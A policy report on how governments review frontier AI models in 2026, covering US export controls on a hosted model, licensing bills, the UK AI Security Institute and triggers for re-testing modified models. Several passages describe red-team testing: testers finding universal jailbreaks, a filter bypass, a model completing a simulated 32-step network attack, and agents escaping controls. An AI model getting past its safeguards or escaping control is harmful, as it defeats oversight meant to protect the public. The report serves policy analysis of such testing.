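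The government's case was therefore strongest for employees who could access the model's weights and weakest for ordinary users, who far outnumbered them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein points out that the House evidently thought existing law did not already cover such use.

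Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

Export controls seem able to work on hosted models, contrary to R Street Institute's argument that they need a physical chokepoint, such as a port where officials can inspect goods. The provider's own servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut off access worldwide within hours. The control was effective but extremely blunt, because it also cut off American customers whom the government did not want to exclude.

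### How voluntary the scheme is

Anthropic had done much of what the June order encourages. It had let officials test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the government still restricted the model days afterwards. Testing before release therefore does not guarantee that the government will leave a model unrestricted, even if the company cooperates fully. This is partly unavoidable, because new jailbreaks appear after launch and an authority needs some way to respond to them.

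Refusing to cooperate now looks risky as well. When Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, discussed the case at a congressional hearing in July, a member of Congress asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward (S&P Global, 2026). He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

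A company that hears this will probably regard the procedure as compulsory. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of approved partners. It said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in particular to the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick also said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which is close to licensing.

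This informal system lacks most of the protections that a licensing law would normally contain. It has no published standard for a safe model, no deadline for a decision and no clear route of appeal. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters don't need their formal agreement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

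The missing protections mattered more because Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration. In March the Pentagon had named it a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials may have been sincerely alarmed by the jailbreak rather than trying to punish Anthropic. But without a public standard, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated Anthropic as it would have treated a rival.

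The episode could also damage CAISI's work. When members of Congress asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the department's assessor. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is therefore giving that model to the department that can restrict it, so the company's lawyers might advise sharing less. CAISI could reduce this concern by publishing rules on when it may share its findings with the officials who enforce export controls.

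### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises a different part of the June order, which lets the NSA director decide both how capable a model must be to count as covered and whether each model meets that standard. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. A badly designed test, such as one that rewards knowledge of old software flaws over the ability to find new ones, could lead the agency to clear a dangerous model and have little reason to notice.

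Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit or university organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who understand cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so unlike the private auditors in Illinois, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

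This would solve the secrecy problem fairly well, because cleared experts could examine the test without publishing it. It would do less to make the assessment independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays many of them. An assessor might be reluctant to tell its main customer that its test was poor. Letting NIST or Congress's own auditors choose the assessors would help.

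Another assessor would also take time, and the developer's 30 days are already short. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and facilities. They could save time by checking the test itself once or twice a year instead of repeating every evaluation.

### Bills for compulsory review

The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

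The deadline protects companies from the open-ended wait that Chinese providers can face under their country's filing system. It also puts the burden of delay on the government, which has to hire enough testers or allow models to be released unexamined. Suppose the reviewers could handle two models a month and five arrived in the same month. They could finish four in the 60 days available, and the fifth could go on sale without a completed review. Developers might learn to submit at busy times. The reviewers could limit the damage by starting with the models that seemed most capable.

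A draft bill in the Senate would let the government block a release. This comes closest to licensing, because the developer could not just wait for the deadline to pass. The value of this power depends heavily on the grounds for using it. If officials could block any model that someone had jailbroken, they could block all of them. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is open to at least narrow jailbreaks, and Reddie also considers perfect safeguards currently unattainable. A workable standard would have to limit how much harmful help, beyond what is already available elsewhere, an attacker can get from a model for a given amount of effort and money.

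The AI Kill Switch Act is about shutting AI down. A shutdown power deals with dangers that appear after a review, such as a new jailbreak or an agent that escapes its controls. The June letter had the same practical effect as a shutdown order, but the government had to present it as an export control. A law written for the purpose could let officials restrict one dangerous function, or order a shutdown for everyone without making the company sort its customers by nationality.

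| Instrument | When the government acts | Must the developer take part? | Can the government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Before and after release | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Before release to trusted partners | No | No |
| Export control letter | After release, in the 2026 case | Yes | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users |
| American AI Security Act | Before release | Yes | It can delay release until its deadline |
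| Senate draft | Before release | Yes | Yes |

Other proposals address some of the same issues. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which includes security testing of frontier models.

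### The argument over licensing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations without any new law, and that companies handed over models that lacked safeguards, which they might resist doing if every result could lead to a ban. Officials can also update a voluntary test as soon as it becomes outdated, while changing a test written into law could take years. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

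Delay can also weaken security. Hospitals and banks can use a strong hacking model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If a licensing office held the model back for 60 days while criminals used a foreign model of similar ability, the delay would help the attackers. This argument is weaker if trusted partners can use the model during the review, as the June order allows.

The first argument for licensing is that some developers may not volunteer for testing. The companies with CAISI agreements have reputations to protect and want good relations with the government. A newer company that is short of money and close to a launch may care much less about either. A voluntary scheme also doesn't itself give officials the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. If testers discovered on day 20 that a model could shut down a power grid, the developer could still release it on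 day 31, unless officials found another law to use against it.

Some developers accept this argument. In its statement objecting to the June letter, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, along with protection against political favouritism. Licensing could also protect these developers from smaller rivals, so their support does not prove that the burden would be light.

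Opponents of licensing can argue that a government with the power to approve every model will use it to reward friends and punish critics, and can cite the treatment of Anthropic. Supporters can cite the same events as evidence that the government already has this power in practice, without the limits that a law would impose. The supporters have the better argument, at least for hosted models. Congress could limit the existing power by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to write meaningful standards and a defined process.

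Whether every advanced model should need permission before release depends partly on how it is distributed and how reliable the tests are. Licensing would prevent more harm with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, so a strong power to suspend it might be enough, although an attacker could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. If the tests often miss dangerous abilities, a licence will give false reassurance, and if they often raise false alarms, licensing will keep useful products off the market. A legislature could start with compulsory testing and a narrow power to block releases, then extend that power once the tests had proved reliable.

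The November 2026 elections made a federal law more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That month, House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI bills and respond quickly when systems malfunction. The caucus has more than two dozen members. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

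Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would normally need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted, that would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

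## The UK AI Security Institute and other technical help from governments

Britain has no register of AI models and no law that lets officials demand a model for testing. Yet its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced American models before their release, with the developers' consent. In return, the developers learn from expert testers how their safeguards fail.

Governments can use technical help like this to achieve some of the aims of registration and licensing without imposing a legal duty on anyone, but it reaches only those who want it. The main programmes differ in whom they help and in what the government gets in return.

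| Who gets help | Programme | What they get | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | UK AI Security Institute | Tests by specialists and reports of weaknesses | Early access to models |
| Organisations exposed to attacks | Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse | Verified software flaws, ranked by urgency | Reports of flaws from industry |
| Organisations exposed to attacks | Trusted-partner access in the US | Advanced models before general release | Better-defended infrastructure |
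| Researchers and small companies | CalCompute, planned in California | Computing power | Research outside the largest companies |
| Companies with new AI products | EU regulatory sandboxes | Supervised testing and legal guidance | An early look at new products |

### How the institute works with developers

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard and that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

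AISI gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. It doesn't need an agreement for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a February 2025 statement published by UK Parliament, the government said the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

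When testers find a way past a model's safeguards, they tell the developer, who can fix the weakness before releasing the model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes this as part of the institute's job in the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

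In September 2025, Anthropic said that testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had found a general method of getting past the filters on its models. The company said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that method. This is the company's own account, but it shows why a developer might welcome government testers, who report weaknesses that a criminal would keep secret.

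AISI has also measured how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined, though protection varied widely. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Developers also improve safeguards for their own reasons, so the progress isn't all due to AISI.

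AISI has published Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. AI safety non-profits around the world use the institute's tools. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute also tests how well models can break into computers. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of a model) completed them in 6 of 10.

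A long chain of steps makes small improvements visible. If every step were equally hard and the model had only one try at each, then:

chance of finishing the attack = (chance of completing one step)^32

The model would then need to succeed at about 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and about 98.4 percent to finish 6 times in 10. Its failure rate per step would have had to fall from 3.7 percent to 1.6 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry. But it explains how a model that looks slightly better on short tasks can become much more dangerous on long ones.

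Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the change precisely. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would do at least this well by luck about 18 percent of the time. The stronger finding is that both versions could finish the attack, but this doesn't show how a model would fare against a real company whose staff noticed the intrusion and responded.

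### Losing access and regaining it

AISI's access proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. According to a letter from AISI, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

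Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' next models either. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. He was confident that the access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

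The institute had apparently done nothing to offend the developers. But its access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and useful test results could not guarantee the goodwill of both. Even a few weeks without access matters for pre-release testing, because a developer may finish and launch a model in that time.

### Budget and staff

AISI is the best-funded agency of its kind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget.

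In spring 2024 the institute had more than 30 researchers in its technical team, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It has recruited well despite offering lower salaries than private companies, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among its main successes. This expertise gives developers a reason to grant the institute access, because they gain little from testers who know less than their own staff.

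### Whether it needs a legal footing

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

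The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a new regulator, separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI.

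ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that new statutory powers should replace voluntary access, and that AISI should work with sector regulators to test AI in the settings where people use it.

A legal right of access would also cover developers who don't volunteer. The American scheme is voluntary too, so it also misses them. Evidence to the committee showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

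However, most developers of advanced models are based in the United States and China, and British law does not apply to them unless they do business in Britain. A rule requiring companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain would have helped AISI little with Mythos 5.1 while nobody outside the US could use it. Such a rule would be more effective once a company wanted British customers, but enforcing it could deprive British hospitals and banks of a model they needed for defence.

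Some businesses also fear the cost of heavy regulation. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, warned against rules that stifle British competitiveness, although she welcomed the government's interest in incident reporting.

The government has moved cautiously. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep considering the full range of interventions. In October he said ministers would legislate wherever necessary, and proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that he had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

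The government may since have gone further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government tabled a clause that month that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes such a clause, Britain will be able to compel access without having created a separate AI regulator.

As a smaller first step, Parliament could pass a law that makes the institute permanent and protects its right to publish. Developers would have little reason to object, and a future minister could not quietly close the institute or suppress its results. The law would protect the staff and experience that a regulator would later need, though it would not have restored access in September.

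### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Organisations other than developers also need help. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers may find the same ones.

US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

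Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* describes three groups of participants. AI companies, or others using their models, look for flaws in software. The software's makers write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. Engineers from government and industry connect these groups by checking that each flaw is real and deciding which to fix first. They also try to keep organisations from scanning for the same flaws.

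An AI model might flag 1,000 possible flaws in a program that many water companies use. Some will be false alarms, and some real flaws will be impossible to exploit in practice. If the engineers can show that 20 of the flaws would let an attacker shut off pumps, a small utility with one computer specialist knows which to fix first.

The White House says Gold Eagle has begun to receive and rank flaws. Participation is voluntary, and the programme cannot order a company to fix anything. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* predicts an early focus on banks and other financial institutions. Anthropic is likely to take part, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

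At the launch, the White House did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would choose software to test, how it would protect sensitive data, or how long participants would keep a flaw secret from everyone else. Secrecy gives the software's maker time to write a patch, but it leaves outside users exposed without knowing it. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse, and its spying work could give it a reason to keep some flaws unfixed. A published deadline for disclosure would reassure companies that their reports lead to repairs.

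Funding and legal protection are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funds for the 2027 financial year. The main legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were authorised only until 30 September 2026, 11 weeks after the launch. Without them, a company's lawyers may advise it not to share information about a flaw.

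In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for this work, was absent from the government's newest AI security project. This is worrying because small utilities and local governments are used to working with CISA.

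Britain has published more results from its own efforts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service helped cut the time to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, and that two pilot schemes using advanced AI have helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 flaws. The government reported these figures itself, but they include repairs as well as discoveries.

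The October Budget included £70 million for a new vulnerability centre and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could help a hospital that an escaped agent had attacked, even if nobody yet knew whose agent it was.

### Early access for trusted partners

Under the June order, trusted partners get advanced models early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government has published no criteria for choosing these partners, so the Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

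The choice has commercial consequences. A software company that gets the model a month before a competitor can fix its products first and advertise them as safer. Without criteria, the competitor can't tell whether officials judged it insecure, forgot about it or favoured its rival, and the government can't easily show that it chose fairly.

Writing good criteria will be difficult because the organisations that most need help may be the least able to protect a powerful model. A large bank has a security team that can control who uses the model and act on what it finds, but a rural hospital may have neither the staff nor the money to do this. Criteria that rewarded only strong security would help organisations that are already well protected and leave the hospital exposed.

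Another part of the order partly addresses this. The Federal Register text requires CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The order also asks officials to look for grant money for developing AI that finds flaws. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the help extends to state and local governments. But it is unclear who will pay. A shared service in which specialists scan many small hospitals' systems would probably help more than giving each hospital its own account.

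### Computing power and advice for smaller organisations

University researchers and small companies often lack the computing power to train or closely study large models. California's SB 53 addresses this with a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, but does not build it. According to Mondaq, the law instead sets up a public-private consortium to develop recommendations for the cluster.

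SB 53 gave the consortium until 1 January 2027 to report, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it separately. CalCompute would need about as much funding as New York's Empire AI to let researchers independently check the claims of California's largest developers.

The EU offers small companies legal and technical guidance. Under the AI Act, each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave member states until August 2026 to do this. The Act requires governments to provide enough resources but doesn't specify an amount, so the quality of the advice will probably vary between countries.

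A start-up with software that ranks job applicants, for example, could agree a test plan with the authority, try the software on real applications and learn whether it treats older applicants unfairly. The authority then writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for violating the Act. The company still has to compensate anyone its experiment harms.

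The sandboxes mainly suit companies that build products on other companies' models. The European Commission also runs an online service desk that answers questions about the Act. Developers of the most advanced models get more personal advice through the Commission's compliance dialogues.

Britain is funding small developers more directly. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the October Budget included £80 million to help British companies solve government problems and £60 million for a fund that invests in AI for industry and physical machines. This support may produce new companies, but officials learn little from it about what the biggest models can do.

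### Whether a helper can also judge

An agency that helps a company may find it hard to judge that company fairly. If AISI's experts suggested a new filter to a developer, and a minister later asked them whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, they would be assessing their own advice. California will forbid its registered AI auditors to do this.

Dependence on goodwill may also make testers hesitate to publish results that embarrass a developer, if the developer can end their access at any time. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring. It reported getting past the safeguards of every system it tested. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, it also warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human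 control, calls for global action*. But both findings concern the industry as a whole, and criticising a single company is harder.

That same day, Burnham offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards. It is therefore becoming an adviser to companies, a source of standards and the government's main expert on the risks, and companies may be unsure in which role it is dealing with them.

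Funding from AI companies can also compromise judgement. Britain's new biosecurity initiative, which is separate from AISI, will receive £165 million in public funds and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers may hesitate to criticise companies that could contribute more than the government.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that companies give AISI access because it helps them. In 2025 the British government described AISI's work as rooted in its partnerships with developers, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). A company has good reason to show an unfinished model to someone who will find flaws and keep quiet until they are fixed, but little reason to volunteer it to an inspector who might punish the company. If testers could impose fines, company lawyers would probably control every conversation with them.

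The reply is persuasive for a purely voluntary scheme. It is weaker where the law guarantees access, because the authority no longer has to offer help to get it. Help still has some value there, since inspectors with a legal right to a model can miss a problem that a cooperative engineer would have pointed out.

The best solution is to separate the two jobs, as the British committee recommends. Australia is planning something similar. In November 2026 its government proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce mandatory standards, including independent evaluation, and a parliamentary committee recommended more money for the country's existing AI Safety Institute.

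The institute and the regulator would still need a rule about what they tell each other. Companies would share less with the institute if it passed every flaw to the regulator, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might not hear about a serious danger. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a useful compromise from the Australian committee. Regulators could not penalise companies using certain information that the companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

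Britain could apply the same rule to AISI's test results. A developer that showed the institute a flaw and fixed it promptly would not face a fine based on that disclosure. The institute would have to tell the regulator about any danger the developer refused to fix, and the regulator could then run its own test and stop the release. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate, and the institute's experts would not have to decide how to punish the developers they helped.

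## When an updated model needs a new entry or a new test

Every regime needs a rule for when a change to a model requires a new entry, report or test. Officials will receive more filings than they can read if the rule is too sensitive, but if it is too loose, a developer can turn a tested model into a very different one while the old results stay on file.

### The triggers compared

Existing laws and proposals use five kinds of trigger, and most combine several.

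| Trigger | Where it applies | What the developer must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Registry proposal (twice a year), Illinois (yearly), New York (every two years) | Confirm or renew its entry | Everything that happens between two dates |
| New or substantially modified model | California, New York, Illinois, American AI Security Act | Publish a report, or submit the model for review under the Security Act | Changes that the developer calls minor |
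| Added training compute | EU rule for companies that modify someone else's model, registry proposal, the 10^26 threshold in state laws | Take on a provider's duties, file a full entry, or start complying | Gains from tools, longer reasoning or a little retraining |
| Changed service | China, FRONTIER Act | Update the filing or repeat the safety assessment in China; publish a report under the FRONTIER Act | Retraining that leaves the service looking the same |
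| Changed risk | EU Code of Practice | Repeat the risk assessment and update the model report | Risks that the developer overlooks or plays down |

Fixed dates are the easiest trigger to enforce, because any official can see that a filing is late. The American states chose the vaguest trigger. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025), but it does not define that phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so each company in effect writes its own definition and has a reason to keep it narrow.

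The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. None of these requires the developer to train the model further, so the definition covers changes that a compute threshold would miss.

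A rule based on changes in deployment fits retraining less well. A developer that made its model much better at hacking, but offered it through the same website on the same terms, could argue that the deployment hadn't changed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, which could cover such cases.

A vague definition of a substantial change matters more if such a change can delay deployment. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. A California developer that calls a change substantial has to publish another report. Under this bill, it might have to wait 60 days, so it would have a strong reason to call the change minor.

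### When another company modifies a model

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its documentation then has to cover only the changes and the new training data. This threshold comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

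Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit for anyone else is 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the model could have 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. A bank that retrained the whole model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute, and would not become a provider. It would need to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to pass the limit.

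A company that modified the model using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 percent of the original's training compute, would become the provider of the modified model. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too. The company would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version.

The guidelines use a different limit if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is one third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a provider if it could not find out the original's training compute, but not if it knew the true figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for its customers. Publishing the figure in a register would solve this problem.

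The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any work the original provider does after the main training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If the original provider added the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no new model to notify. This difference is reasonable because the original provider already has all the duties and must keep its documentation up to date.

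Cases where several companies modify a model in turn are harder to deal with. If three companies each added 30 percent of the original compute, none would pass one third of the original total, but the last version would have been trained with almost twice the original compute.

### When later training crosses a threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. California and New York count both amounts, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model passes the 10^26 threshold halfway through the later training. If the developer had not previously intended to pass the threshold, it becomes a frontier developer when it starts the later training intending to do so. It must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the improved version.

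In the EU, the same training would not require a new notice, because the model was already far above the 10^25 threshold and remains the same model. The registry proposal would require a first full entry, because its main compute threshold is also 10^26. If the model were already in the register, the 22 percent increase would still require a full entry, because the proposal allows an increase of only 20 percent without one.

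If a different company did the extra training, the EU would not treat it as a provider, because 22 percent is less than one third. The American FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts compute for "the original training run" and for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the first 9 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward the second company's total, and the company becomes a frontier developer by adding the rest.

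Under that reading, anyone who slightly retrained a model that was already above the threshold would become a frontier developer, even a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars. A court might prefer to count only the second company's own training, but then nobody might owe a report for the combined model. National Law Review advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment under New York's act. With a one-third rule like the EU's, these companies could more easily tell whether they are covered.

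### The European timetable for updating reports

The EU relies on a voluntary code for updates by the original developer. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. This trigger is much broader than one based on training compute, since the grounds include further training, access to more tools, more computation for each answer, a near miss, and new test methods that cast doubt on old results.

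The timetable has four parts:

- If a company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the change to customers.
- It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.
- It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.
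- It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing else has triggered an update.

The six-month rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed.

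The Code makes a company think before it releases an update but doesn't give officials time to object, because the AI Office may see the report only after customers have the new version. If a company approved a report and released the update on Monday 2 November, the report would be due on 9 November, or as late as 30 November with the extension.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can set by date, amount of training or number of users who gain access. These tests are a sensible way to notice gradual change, because several small updates can add up to a large one. Their weakness is that the company decides when a change has become material.

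### What a compute trigger misses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A harness is the software that passes a task to a model, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. The model was scored on the same puzzle test with two harnesses, the second of which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The training compute was the same for both scores, so a trigger based on compute would have detected no change. Puzzle scores do not measure danger, and a harness may help much less with other tasks. Still, an entry with only the lower score would have badly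 underestimated the model's ability on this test, and an entry that named neither harness would have been impossible to interpret.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the AI Security Institute found that letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results in simulated attacks by up to 59 percent. An attacker would need money to do this, but no special skill.

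*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed gains from tools, better prompting and similar techniques, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced each gain. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. With a fivefold gain on a task, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would perform that task like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, but California's law would not cover the improved model. The gains differ between tasks, so a single figure cannot describe a model's overall improvement.

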